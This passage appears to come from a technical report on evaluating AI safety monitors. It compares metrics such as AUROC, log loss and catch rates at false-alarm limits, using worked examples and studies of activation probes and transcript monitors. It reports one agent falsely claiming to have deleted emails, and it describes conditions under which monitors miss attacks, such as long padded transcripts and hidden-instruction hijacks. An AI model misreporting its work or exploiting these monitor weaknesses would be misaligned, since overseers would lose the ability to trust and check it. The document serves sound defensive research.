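The even spread still gives high base rates more influence on the penalty, because a monitor has more attacks to miss when attacks are more common. If the monitor misses an attack throughout this range, base rates above 1 in 1,000 account for about 91% of the penalty. In this example, an attack with a balanced score of 0.4 also gets the same penalty as one with a score of 0.0001, since neither would raise an alarm at any base rate in the range. An evaluator who cares about confident misses should report the attack scores too.

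When the plausible base rates of attacks fall in a narrow range, reweighting scores to a single rate is simplest. When they span several orders of magnitude, reporting scores at a few separate rates is more informative than reporting an average, because readers can see where the ranking of monitors changes.

### Judging monitors on attacks alone

Scoring a monitor requires harmless cases as well as attacks. If only attacks were scored, a monitor that gives every action a score of 1 would have a log loss of zero and a perfect catch rate.

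Lerch and colleagues call this mistake the forecaster's dilemma. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012 after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. The scientists were finally cleared in 2015. A seismologist who predicted a catastrophe every week would have looked better in such a trial, because courts hold these trials only after a disaster, not after a false alarm.

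Lerch and colleagues show that it is safe to select cases by the forecast, but not by the outcome. An evaluator may therefore check how many of the actions that a monitor scored above 0.5 were attacks. In their simulations, selecting by outcome distorted the results most when outcomes were hard to predict. When the signal was strong, the honest forecast scored better even on the extreme cases alone. Subtle attacks are hard to predict, so an attack-only test is most misleading for them.

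*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that merely separating forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. This is a fair objection to judging a monitor by either class average alone, but not to judging it by the weighted sum of the two, which is an ordinary proper score.

### How well calibrated suspicion scores are

Correcting for the base rate only helps if the scores were calibrated on the test set, and they often aren't. Most of the evidence comes from guard models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, rather than from monitors of agents. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Cases are grouped into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of positive cases, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

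*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard's expected calibration error averaged 28.5% over seven sets of prompts, ranging from 9.0% to 68.1%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma tended to be overconfident. The direction of the error can differ between methods. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) consistently gave lower scores than the reference language model.

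A monitor can also rank documents well even when its scores are badly scaled. Biswas asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether each document contained a prompt injection and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. On one group of attacks, the model had an AUROC of 0.909, but its scores were so low that a threshold set on other data missed 80.5% of those attacks.

Developers can recalibrate scores with labelled data. Platt scaling replaces the log-odds x of each score with a × x + b, and fits a and b by minimising log loss. Temperature scaling adjusts only a, so it can reduce overconfidence but leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It therefore can't correct for the base rate, which requires a change in b. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, instead of a smooth curve. It is more flexible, but if its lowest step contains no attacks in the labelled data,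 it assigns that step a score of exactly 0, and a later attack on that step has infinite log loss.

Three recent studies report the effect:

- Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, recalibrated a monitor that checks an agent's plan before it runs. Its score comes from a simple statistical model of nine features of the plan, not from a language model.
- *Gate AI* (2026) recalibrated a detector of attacks on language models.
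- Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, recalibrated a confidence score for agents doing simulated household tasks.

| Study | Method | ECE before and after | Brier score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Platt scaling | 0.085 → 0.013 | 0.051 → 0.041 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Isotonic regression | 0.085 → 0.012 | 0.051 → 0.038 |
| *Gate AI* | Isotonic regression | 0.0081 → 0.0016 | 0.0158 → 0.0153 |
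| Zhang and colleagues | Platt scaling | 0.463 → 0.006 | – |

Hossain and colleagues chose Platt scaling because they had only 60 cases for calibration and feared that isotonic regression would overfit. They also say that Platt scaling had the lowest ECE, but in their own results isotonic regression had a slightly lower one (0.012 versus 0.013). That difference is too small to be meaningful with 128 test cases.

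In the test set, 103 of the 128 plans were unsafe, a base rate of 80%. One of the monitor's thresholds for blocking a plan is a score of 0.75. If that score is calibrated on this test set, it is slightly below the base rate, so it is weak evidence that the plan is safe. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe in deployment, the corrected score would be about 0.0007.

Training a model to predict probabilities may improve calibration more than adjusting its scores afterwards. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) trained a guard model to estimate the chance that an unfinished response would end up unsafe. The original model completed each response 16 times, and the training target was the share of completions that a judge model considered unsafe. Compared with the best existing method, the average Brier score fell by 79.6% and the average ECE by 71.9%. In one test, the Brier score was 0.014 against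 0.115 for the strongest competitor, and the ECE was 0.025 against 0.098. The test prompts came from the same three datasets as the training prompts, which probably helped. The study also didn't compare this approach with Platt scaling or isotonic regression of the older models' scores.

### Why a low calibration error is not enough

A monitor that gives every action a score equal to the base rate of attacks is useless because it can't distinguish attacks from other actions, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. All its scores fall into one bin, where the average score equals the share of attacks. When one action in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that gives every action a score of zero has an ECE of only 0.001.

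Zhang and colleagues greatly improved ECE with Platt scaling, but their decisions were no better. Scaling kept the cases in the same order, and they chose the best thresholds with and without it. Recalibration would have helped an operator who had already set a threshold from costs. *Gate AI* shows a milder version of the same pattern, in which ECE fell by 80% but the Brier score fell by only 3%.

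*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) argues that calibration metrics should play no role in judging the quality of probabilities, because these metrics ignore how well the scores separate the classes. It recommends a proper score instead. For developers who want to know what recalibration would gain, it recommends calibration loss, which is the amount the average penalty falls when the scores are recalibrated. For the uncorrected monitor in the earlier table, recalibration reduces the total penalty from 198.5 to 5.3, so about 97% of the original loss was due to calibration. The monitor that always outputs 0.001 has no calibration loss, but its total penalty stays at 7.9.

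A better proper score doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) predicted whether language models would solve maths problems. On one set of competition problems, a method improved the Brier score by 0.18 over a simple baseline, but its AUROC was 0.11 lower than the best baseline's.

Flores and colleagues add that an operator with a single threshold doesn't need the monitor to be calibrated at every score. The operator only needs cases scored above the threshold to have a probability of being attacks that is higher than the threshold, and cases scored below it to have a lower one. For rare attacks, the relevant scores are often near 0.01. An ECE with ten equal-width bins puts every score from 0 to 0.1 into the same bin, so it can't show whether the monitor is calibrated near 0.01.

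### Long transcripts

A single correction also fails if the same score means different things for short and long transcripts. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that reads a user's emails and pays the user's debts to friends. They padded the transcripts with irrelevant email and file searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens. Each malicious transcript had a harmless version that was identical except for the violation, such as a payment to an address with one letter changed. Monitors built on seven Claude models gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

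On transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher scores than malicious ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average difference between malicious and harmless transcripts shrank to about zero in the group of longest transcripts. Yang and colleagues then had one model extract the relevant facts from the transcript and another judge only those facts. This restored a difference of more than 1.5 points for most types of violation. The study covers one task with artificial padding. Its models are from the Claude 3.5 to 4.5 generations, so newer monitors may perform better.

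Where harmless runs score higher than malicious ones, neither a base-rate correction nor Platt scaling with a positive slope can help, because both preserve the order of the scores. Yang and colleagues consider AUROC inadequate for detecting this problem, but computing it separately for long transcripts would reveal a reversal as a value below 0.5. Longer transcripts may also get higher scores whether or not they are malicious. Neither AUROC within one length group nor the difference between the malicious and harmless averages would reveal this, so evaluators should compare the scores of harmless runs across length groups before applying one threshold to all transcripts.

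## Two monitors scored by each metric: a worked example

The metric, the base rate and the cost of a missed attack can each change which monitor looks better. Two invented monitors, simple enough to check by hand, show how. Both read the same 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless actions:

| Monitor | Score | Attacks with this score | Harmless actions with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 800 | 5 |
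| A | 0.001 | 200 | 995 |
| B | 0.9 | 500 | 5 |
| B | 0.4 | 480 | 95 |
| B | 0.05 | 20 | 900 |

Monitor A gives only extreme scores, including a 0.001 to a fifth of the attacks. Monitor B gives a middling 0.4 to almost half of the attacks and to 9.5% of the harmless actions. (Monitor A makes the confident misses here, whereas monitor B made the one in the earlier example of the stolen passwords.) The example treats these shares as exact, so chance doesn't affect the results.

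Having only two or three distinct scores is realistic, since some language models produce hardly more. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models that answered yes-or-no questions and stated their confidence. Across 25 model-dataset pairings, the stated confidence gave an operator 1 to 13 distinct levels at which to set a threshold.

### Ranking and catch rates

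Monitor B has a higher AUROC (0.963) than monitor A (0.898). When each attack is paired with each harmless action, the attack scores higher in 93.0% of pairs under B and 79.6% under A. In most of A's other pairs, both actions score 0.001, and AUROC counts each tie as half.

Which monitor catches more attacks depends on the false-alarm limit. At thresholds that give each monitor a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, A catches 80% of attacks and B catches 50%, so A is better under a limit of 1%. Under a limit of 10%, the operator of B can also flag actions scored 0.4, which raises its catch rate to 98%. A's catch rate stays at 80% because it gives no scores between 0.001 and 0.95, so its next threshold would flag every action and exceed the limit. Recalibrating A wouldn't help because recalibration can't turn one score into several, as Sun and colleagues point out.

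Partial AUROC up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, divided by the width of that range, is 0.789 for A and 0.716 for B. A scores higher, although B catches more attacks at 10%, because A's curve is higher up to a false-alarm rate of about 6.7% when each group of tied scores is drawn as a straight line.

### Brier score and log loss on balanced data

The average penalties on each class are:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
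|---|---|---|
| Brier score, attacks | 0.2016 | 0.1959 |
| Brier score, harmless actions | 0.0045 | 0.0215 |
| Log loss, attacks | 1.423 | 0.552 |
| Log loss, harmless actions | 0.016 | 0.106 |

On balanced data, each overall score is the plain average of the scores for the two classes. Monitor A does slightly better on the Brier score (0.103 against 0.109 for B), but B does much better on log loss (0.329 against 0.719 for A).

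The Brier score and log loss disagree because they weight thresholds differently. Half of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, where B misses 50% of attacks and A misses 20%, with equal false alarms. Log loss gives much more weight to low thresholds, where A still misses 20% and B misses 2% or none. A's 200 confident misses account for 96% of its total log loss.

B's Brier score also suffers from poor calibration. The share of attacks in each score group shows how far the scores are from the right probabilities:

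| Monitor and score | Attacks in the group, balanced data | Attacks in the group, 1 attack per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.95 | 99.4% | 13.8% |
| A, 0.001 | 16.7% | 0.020% |
| B, 0.9 | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| B, 0.4 | 83.5% | 0.50% |
| B, 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |

On the balanced set, B's score of 0.4 should have been 0.835. If the evaluator replaced every score with the share in the middle column, B would have the better Brier score, 0.052 to A's 0.086, and would still lead on log loss, 0.191 to 0.285. A's narrow win on the Brier score is therefore not evidence that its scores carry more information about this test set.

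### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is an attack in deployment, and that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The thresholds then give:

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision, balanced data | Precision, 1 in 1,000 | Alarms per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.95 | 80% | 0.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 5,795 |
| B, 0.9 | 50% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 9.1% | 5,495 |
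| B, 0.4 | 98% | 10% | 90.7% | 0.97% | 100,880 |

Flagging everything, the only other option with either monitor, has a precision of 0.1%.

At B's lower threshold, about 102 of every 103 alarms are false. Real detectors can be even worse. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that theirs, which had an AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of 0.40% at this base rate.

Changing the base rate doesn't affect AUROC or the catch rates, but it reverses the monitors' ranking by area under the precision-recall curve. With tied cases treated as a group, B leads 0.941 to 0.895 on balanced data, but A leads 0.111 to 0.050 when 1 in 1,000 cases is an attack. The ranking switches when attacks make up about 19% of cases. Almost half of the attacks B catches have a score of 0.4, and when attacks are rare, harmless actions with that score far outnumber them.

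Ranking the monitors by F1 at each one's best threshold produces a reversal for the same reason. B leads on balanced data, 0.942 to 0.886, and A leads at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 0.235 to 0.154. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same kind of reversal for both metrics and recommends plotting each metric against the base rate instead of reporting it at one rate. This would also stop researchers from picking the rate at which their method wins.

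Which monitor finds more attacks also depends on how many actions a team can review. If the team could read 1,000 of a million actions, picking at random among those with the top score, it would find about 138 attacks with A and 91 with B. With 100,000 reviews, it would find about 819 with A and 976 with B. The two monitors find the same number at roughly 67,600 reviews, or 6.8% of all actions, which is far more than most teams could read.

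### A constant score that beats both

At the deployment base rate, penalties on attacks get a weight of 0.001 and penalties on harmless actions get 0.999. With the monitors' original scores, A now has the lower log loss, 0.0174 against B's 0.107. The ranking reverses because harmless actions supply 99.5% of B's total. B gives each harmless action a score of at least 0.05, and the small penalties add up over 999 harmless actions for every attack. A has the lower log loss whenever attacks make up less than about 9.4% of cases.

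But the useless monitor that gives every action 0.001 has a log loss of 0.0079 and beats them both.

The penalties for 1,000 actions, one of them an attack, show how this happens:

| Monitor | The attack, on average | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| A, original scores | 1.4 | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| B, original scores | 0.6 | 106.1 | 106.7 |

Almost all of monitor A's 16.0 comes from about five harmless actions that it scores 0.95. That score would be accurate if 95% of the actions given it were attacks, but only 13.8% are. Both monitors do much better than the constant on the attack, but they lose more than they gain there by scoring harmless actions too high.

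One way to spot this problem is to divide a monitor's log loss by the log loss of a constant prediction equal to the base rate. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) calls the result normalized entropy and says industry prefers it to raw log loss because it allows comparisons across base rates. Monitor A scores 2.2 and monitor B scores 13.5, both worse than the constant's 1. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* advises developers to discard or recalibrate any system that scores above 1. Discarding A or B would be a mistake because both rank actions well.

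The Brier score has the same problem. The constant gets 0.0010, against 0.0047 for A and 0.0217 for B. A monitor that always answered 0 would do only one millionth worse than the constant, although its log loss would be infinite. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. The expected Brier score depends on the absolute distance between the forecast and the true probability, so if that probability is 0.001, a forecast of 0 does better than any forecast above 0.002. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, warns that the Brier score tends to favour naive systems when one class is rare, and suggests log loss where missing rare events should carry a heavy penalty. In this example, though, log loss also favours a naive system until the evaluator corrects the scores.

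### After correcting for the base rate

The exact correction replaces each score with the fraction of its group that would be attacks in deployment (the last column of the table of score groups). A's score of 0.95 becomes 0.138, and B's score of 0.4 becomes 0.005. Log loss falls to 0.0042 for A and 0.0049 for B, both now lower than the constant's. The normalized values are 0.53 and 0.62.

A keeps its lead even though its confident misses now look worse. Those attacks get a corrected score of about 0.0002 and a penalty of 8.5 each, but they are only 20% of attacks. B leaves 48% of attacks in its middle group at 0.005, with a penalty of 5.3 each, which adds up to a larger total penalty. If attacks made up more than about 12% of cases, B would do better with the corrected scores.

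Shifting the odds from a balanced set to the deployment rate is not enough here, because it assumes that the scores were calibrated on the balanced set, and neither monitor's were. It gives 0.0060 for A and 0.0062 for B, which also beats the constant but understates what either monitor can do. A's score of 0.001 was about 167 times too low for the balanced set and is about five times too high for deployment. Shifting the odds lowers it to about 0.000001, which is about 200 times too low for deployment.

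### Which monitor costs less

An operator's choice of monitor depends on how bad a missed attack is. The table gives the expected loss per action when one action in 1,000 is an attack, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and each monitor uses its best threshold. The last column gives the expected loss without a monitor, from flagging either nothing or everything, whichever gives the lower loss.

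| Cost of a missed attack | Monitor A | Monitor B | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 527 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.527 |
| 1,000 | 0.205 | 0.120 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.300 | 0.999 |

If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, A's misses add 0.001 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.020 to its expected loss, and its false alarms add 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.005. B's best threshold is 0.9, where it has the same false alarms as A but misses half of the attacks. If a miss counts 1,000 times as much, B does better than A with a threshold of 0.4. B's false alarms then add 0.100 to its expected loss, but it misses only 2% of attacks, and A has no comparable option.

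*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) recommends dividing a system's cost by the figure in the last column, so that a score above 1 means the system is worse than none. At a cost of 100, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.55. At a cost of 1,000, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.12.

The two monitors break even when the line between them has the same slope as the equal-cost lines, which *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, by Provost and Fawcett, calls iso-performance lines. Moving from A to B at a threshold of 0.4 raises the catch rate by 18 points and the false-alarm rate by 9.5 points, a slope of about 1.89. The equal-cost lines have a slope of 999 divided by the cost of a miss, so the slopes match when that cost is 999 × 9.5 / 18, or about 527.

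That figure depends heavily on the base rate. If one action in 100 were an attack, the monitors would break even when a missed attack is about 52 times as bad as a false alarm. At one in 10,000, the ratio would be about 5,280. On balanced data it is 0.53, so B scores better for anyone who considers a missed attack more than about half as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator who added up the weighted errors on the balanced test set would choose B for nearly every operator, including many for whom A is better in deployment.

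Some operators can say only that a missed attack is 100 to 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If they assume a uniform distribution over the logarithm of this ratio, their expected loss is 0.083 with A and 0.100 with B, even if they can adjust the threshold once they know more. A is better over most of the range, though the range includes the break-even point.

These costs also assume that the operator has corrected the scores or found the best thresholds from data. At a cost of 100, an operator who read the original scores as probabilities would flag everything scored above 0.0099. This threshold gives the right decisions with A, but with B it flags every action and costs 0.999, about ten times as much as having no monitor.

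An operator can also combine the two monitors. Provost and Fawcett show that a hybrid of several classifiers can match the best of them for any base rate and any weighting of the two kinds of error, and can sometimes beat it. Suppose the false-alarm limit is 5%. An operator who applied A to a random 53% of actions and B, with its threshold of 0.4, to the rest would catch 88.5% of attacks. At the same limit, A alone would catch about 81% and B alone about 73%, even if the operator flagged random subsets of actions with tied scores to reach the limit exactly.

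### Winners by metric

The two monitors were built to disagree, but changes of winner are common in real comparisons too: in *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical prediction models, the top model changed on 28 of 48 datasets when log loss replaced AUROC. For A and B, the results are:

| Metric | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | B, 0.963 to 0.898 | A's missed attacks tie with nearly all harmless actions |
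| Partial AUROC up to 10% | A, 0.789 to 0.716 | A catches more at most false-alarm rates below 10% |
| Catch rate, 1% limit | A, 80% to 50% | Only the top scores fit within the limit |
| Catch rate, 10% limit | B, 98% to 80% | B's 0.4 group now fits as well |
| Precision-recall area, balanced | B, 0.941 to 0.895 | B's 0.4 group is mostly attacks |
| Precision-recall area, 1 in 1,000 | A, 0.111 to 0.050 | B's 0.4 group is almost all harmless |
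| Brier score, balanced | A, 0.103 to 0.109 | B's 0.4 is far too low for a group that is 83.5% attacks |
| Log loss, balanced | B, 0.329 to 0.719 | A gives 20% of attacks a score of 0.001 |
| Log loss, 1 in 1,000, original scores | Constant, 0.0079, ahead of A (0.0174) and B (0.107) | Both monitors' scores are too high for harmless actions |
| Log loss, 1 in 1,000, corrected scores | A, 0.0042 to 0.0049 | B leaves 48% of attacks at 0.005 |
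| Expected cost, a miss costs 100 | A, 0.025 to 0.055 | B's extra catches aren't worth its false alarms |
| Expected cost, a miss costs 1,000 | B, 0.120 to 0.205 | Avoiding A's misses is worth the extra false alarms |

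## Studies in which the metric changed the verdict

Many published comparisons of AI monitors report too few metrics to show whether a different metric would change the winner. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, scores lie detectors for language models by AUROC and by the catch rate at a threshold of 0.5, and leaves tests at strict false-alarm limits to future work.

### An audit with thresholds fixed in advance

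Gao's audit asks whether monitors that read a model's activations would still work as alarms if the operator had to fix the threshold beforehand. On each of four benchmarks it compares a monitor that reads only visible information (mostly text), one that reads activations, and one that combines the two. The benchmarks define a positive case differently:

- **High-stakes inputs:** the text describes a situation in which a mistake could do serious harm.
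- **Refusals:** the model Llama-3.2-3B is about to refuse a request.
- **Hijacked agents:** an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. The cases come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks.
- **Failed web tasks:** an agent is about to fail a task in customer-management software. These cases come from ST-WebAgentBench.

Only the hijacked-agent benchmark contains attacks. The other three test how well monitors work as alarms, but not how well they catch dangerous actions.

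Gao used separate harmless cases to set each threshold high enough to give 95% confidence that at most 5% (or 10%) of new harmless cases would raise an alarm. For the hijacked agents, the thresholds were the second-highest of 100 harmless scores for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit, and only a score above the threshold raised an alarm. The web benchmark had 23 harmless cases for this step, too few to certify even the 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold there.

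For the two agent benchmarks, Gao fixed the models and thresholds before seeing any test results, used each test set once and kept the runs that failed for technical reasons. The other two analyses also used frozen data splits, but Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks. The results were:

| Benchmark | Monitor | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit (actual false alarms) | Caught at the 10% limit (actual false alarms) |
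|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
| | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| Hijacked agents | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
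| | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| Failed web tasks | Text | 0.850 | – | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | – | – |
| | Both | 0.871 | – | – |

Gao decided in advance that a usable alarm should catch at least 80% of positive cases at both false-alarm limits, and no monitor did. On the first two benchmarks, part of the shortfall comes from thresholds set higher than necessary. The combined monitor for high-stakes inputs had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% under the 10% limit, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more cases without exceeding the limit. On refusals, dropping the confidence requirement raised the activation monitor's catch rate at the 10% limit to 81.3%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 11.4%, above the limit.

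About a fifth of the requests in the refusal test set had also appeared in the training data. Leaving them out changed the results little. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.942 and caught 70.7% and 76.6% of refusals at the two limits.

### High AUROC, no catches

The hijacked-agent test has the largest gap between ranking and catching. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and scored the first request it made after reading the hidden instructions. A case counted as caught if any run in which the agent obeyed those instructions scored above the threshold, and as a false alarm if any harmless run did. Of the 82 cases in which the agent made such a request, 38 had at least one harmful run, 75 had at least one harmless run, and 31 had both.

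A secondary monitor averaged the activations over the whole request instead of reading only the last token. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit.

These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the AUROC compares single runs while the catch rate counts whole cases, and a threshold for whole cases has to exceed the highest of several harmless scores. The monitor raised no false alarms on the 75 harmless cases at either limit, so its thresholds were stricter than this test required. The result is strong evidence against using this monitor with those thresholds, but a lower threshold might have caught more. An operator who saw only the AUROC would not have known about the problem.

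The other monitors for hijacked agents had the opposite problem at the 10% limit. The activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors on 15 (20.0%). Gao calculated that if the test cases had come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The harmless cases therefore probably differed between the two sets, even though the code and thresholds were the same.

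The catch rate also depended on how many runs made up a case. In an analysis after the main test, Gao reset the thresholds for cases with a single run. At the 5% limit, the text monitor then caught 5 of 14 positive cases, compared with 2 of 38 when each case had ten runs. Results also varied by type of task, which the pooled rates did not show. All the catches at the 5% limit, and both of the text monitor's false alarms, came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where its false-alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with the pooled rate of 2.7%.

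### A training change that AUROC would have rejected

Gao also retrained the activation monitor for refusals to maximise partial AUROC at false-alarm rates up to 10%. The full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the catch rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by full AUROC would have kept the original monitor, although the retrained one was better on both kinds of error at that limit.

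This reversal shows only that the two metrics can disagree. Gao tried the change after seeing the test results and calls the experiment exploratory. A separate version for the 5% limit, with its design fixed in advance, lowered the catch rate from 71.9% to 57.4%. Training for the false-alarm rates that matter is sensible, but this audit doesn't show that it works reliably.

The samples are also small. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases for the hijacked-agent test but got 38, and so labels that evidence insufficient. Both agent benchmarks used activations from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao warns that the four benchmarks are not a random sample, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail.

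### Probes and language models on high-stakes inputs

Gao's first benchmark comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which compared two kinds of monitor, probes and language models. The probes read activations from Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tested all the monitors on six datasets, each balanced so that half the texts were high-stakes.

The probes had a higher average AUROC than Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller language model that the researchers prompted to judge the same texts, but Llama-3.1-8B caught more high-stakes texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the best probe caught 43% of them and the best language model caught 55%.

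The size of this reversal is unclear because the paper gives two figures for Llama-3.1-8B's average AUROC. One appendix reports 0.877, below the main probe's 0.916, but a table in the next appendix reports 0.916, equal to the probe's. Neither figure reveals that Llama-3.1-8B is better than the probe at a 1% limit.

The probes needed only about a millionth of the computation. The researchers suggest using them as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more. That would send at least a fifth of harmless traffic to the next monitor, which would have to use little computation.

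### Predicting when agents will fail

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, between a monitor of the same name and several older methods. The monitor reads an agent's run step by step and predicts whether it will soon fail. One of the older methods, a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), learns which combinations of activity are normal in successful runs and flags runs that depart from them.

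The positive cases are failures rather than attacks, and they are common, making up between 34% and 78% of runs depending on the benchmark. The precision-recall area in the table measures how well each method ranked individual steps, counting a step as positive if the run failed within the next three steps. The other columns are for whole runs, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm limit. Warning time is the share of a failed run that remained at the first alarm, or zero if there was no alarm.

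| Benchmark | Precision-recall area, PrefixGuard | Precision-recall area, PCA | Failed runs caught, PrefixGuard | Failed runs caught, PCA | Warning time, PrefixGuard | Warning time, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.836 | 0.440 | 51.4% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.699 | 0.427 | 99.7% | 100% | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| SkillsBench | 0.591 | 0.246 | 74.1% | 100% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| TerminalBench | 0.556 | 0.122 | 96.4% | 100% | 22.4% | 4.2% |

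PrefixGuard has a much higher precision-recall area than PCA on every benchmark. But PCA catches a clearly larger share of failed runs on SkillsBench and a slightly larger share on TerminalBench, and the two are practically tied on τ²-Bench. PCA's false-alarm rate on SkillsBench was 9.9% against PrefixGuard's 9.0%, so more false alarms don't explain its lead there.

A third method, a small neural network that saw only tool names and their status codes, ranked second on both metrics on SkillsBench. PrefixGuard had the highest precision-recall area (0.591), followed by the small network (0.468) and PCA (0.246). The order reversed for catch rate, with PCA at 100%, the small network at 98.4% and PrefixGuard at 74.1%. The order of the three methods also reversed between the two metrics on TerminalBench.

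The two metrics can disagree this much because one scores every step, while the other measures only whether the run had an alarm before its last step. Which metric matters more depends on what the alarm is for. PCA is good enough for sorting failed runs afterwards. Someone who wants to stop a run in time would prefer PrefixGuard on τ²-Bench and TerminalBench, where it warned much earlier. On SkillsBench, PCA warned slightly earlier on average, so PrefixGuard has no advantage there on either measure of alarms.

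Huang and colleagues also tested simpler monitors that sort each run into one of a few dozen states and give each state a single risk score. On WebArena, the version with up to 64 states had a precision-recall area of 0.798 but raised no alarms at the 10% limit. In this extreme case of tied scores, so many successful runs had reached the highest-risk state that flagging it would have exceeded the limit, so the threshold had to be set above every score the monitor could give.

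### Probes for deceptive reports

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes on agents that mislead their users. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. The researchers labeled each report using the verdict of a judge model, which compared the report with the record of the agent's actions. They then replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations.

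The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 5% it caught all of them. A combined detector that also looked for omissions and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 17.9%, 35.9% and 74.4% at the same false-alarm rates. The first detector scored higher on every measure, but the two have different targets, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

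The jump in catch rate from 18.9% to 100% matters more than the order. An operator who can accept only a 1% false-alarm rate would find the probe nearly useless, while one who can accept 5% might think it perfect. The 5% figure could mislead the second operator, though, because false alarms are counted per turn and catches per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, and if false alarms were independent, a rate of 5% per turn would flag about 56% of harmless runs of that length.

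### Where the order changes

The comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Winner by the first metric | Winner by the second metric | Does the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, high-stakes inputs: text or activations | AUROC: activations, 0.945 to 0.940 | Catch rate at the 10% limit: text, 66.6% to 64.6% | Yes, but well within chance |
| Gao, refusals: text or activations | AUROC: activations, 0.934 to 0.899 | Catch rate at the 10% limit: activations, 77.8% to 74.1% | No |
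| Gao, hijacked agents: text or activations | AUROC: activations, 0.803 to 0.786 | Catch rate at the 10% limit: text, 57.9% to 52.6% | Yes, by two cases |
| Gao, refusals: original or new training | AUROC: original, 0.934 to 0.918 | Catch rate at the 10% limit: new, 81.1% to 77.8% | Yes, but the 5% version failed |
| High-stakes inputs: probes or Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC: probes, or a tie | Catch rate at 1% false alarms: Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, unless AUROC is tied |
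| High-stakes inputs: probes or 1-billion-parameter models | AUROC: probes | Catch rate at 1% false alarms: probes | No |
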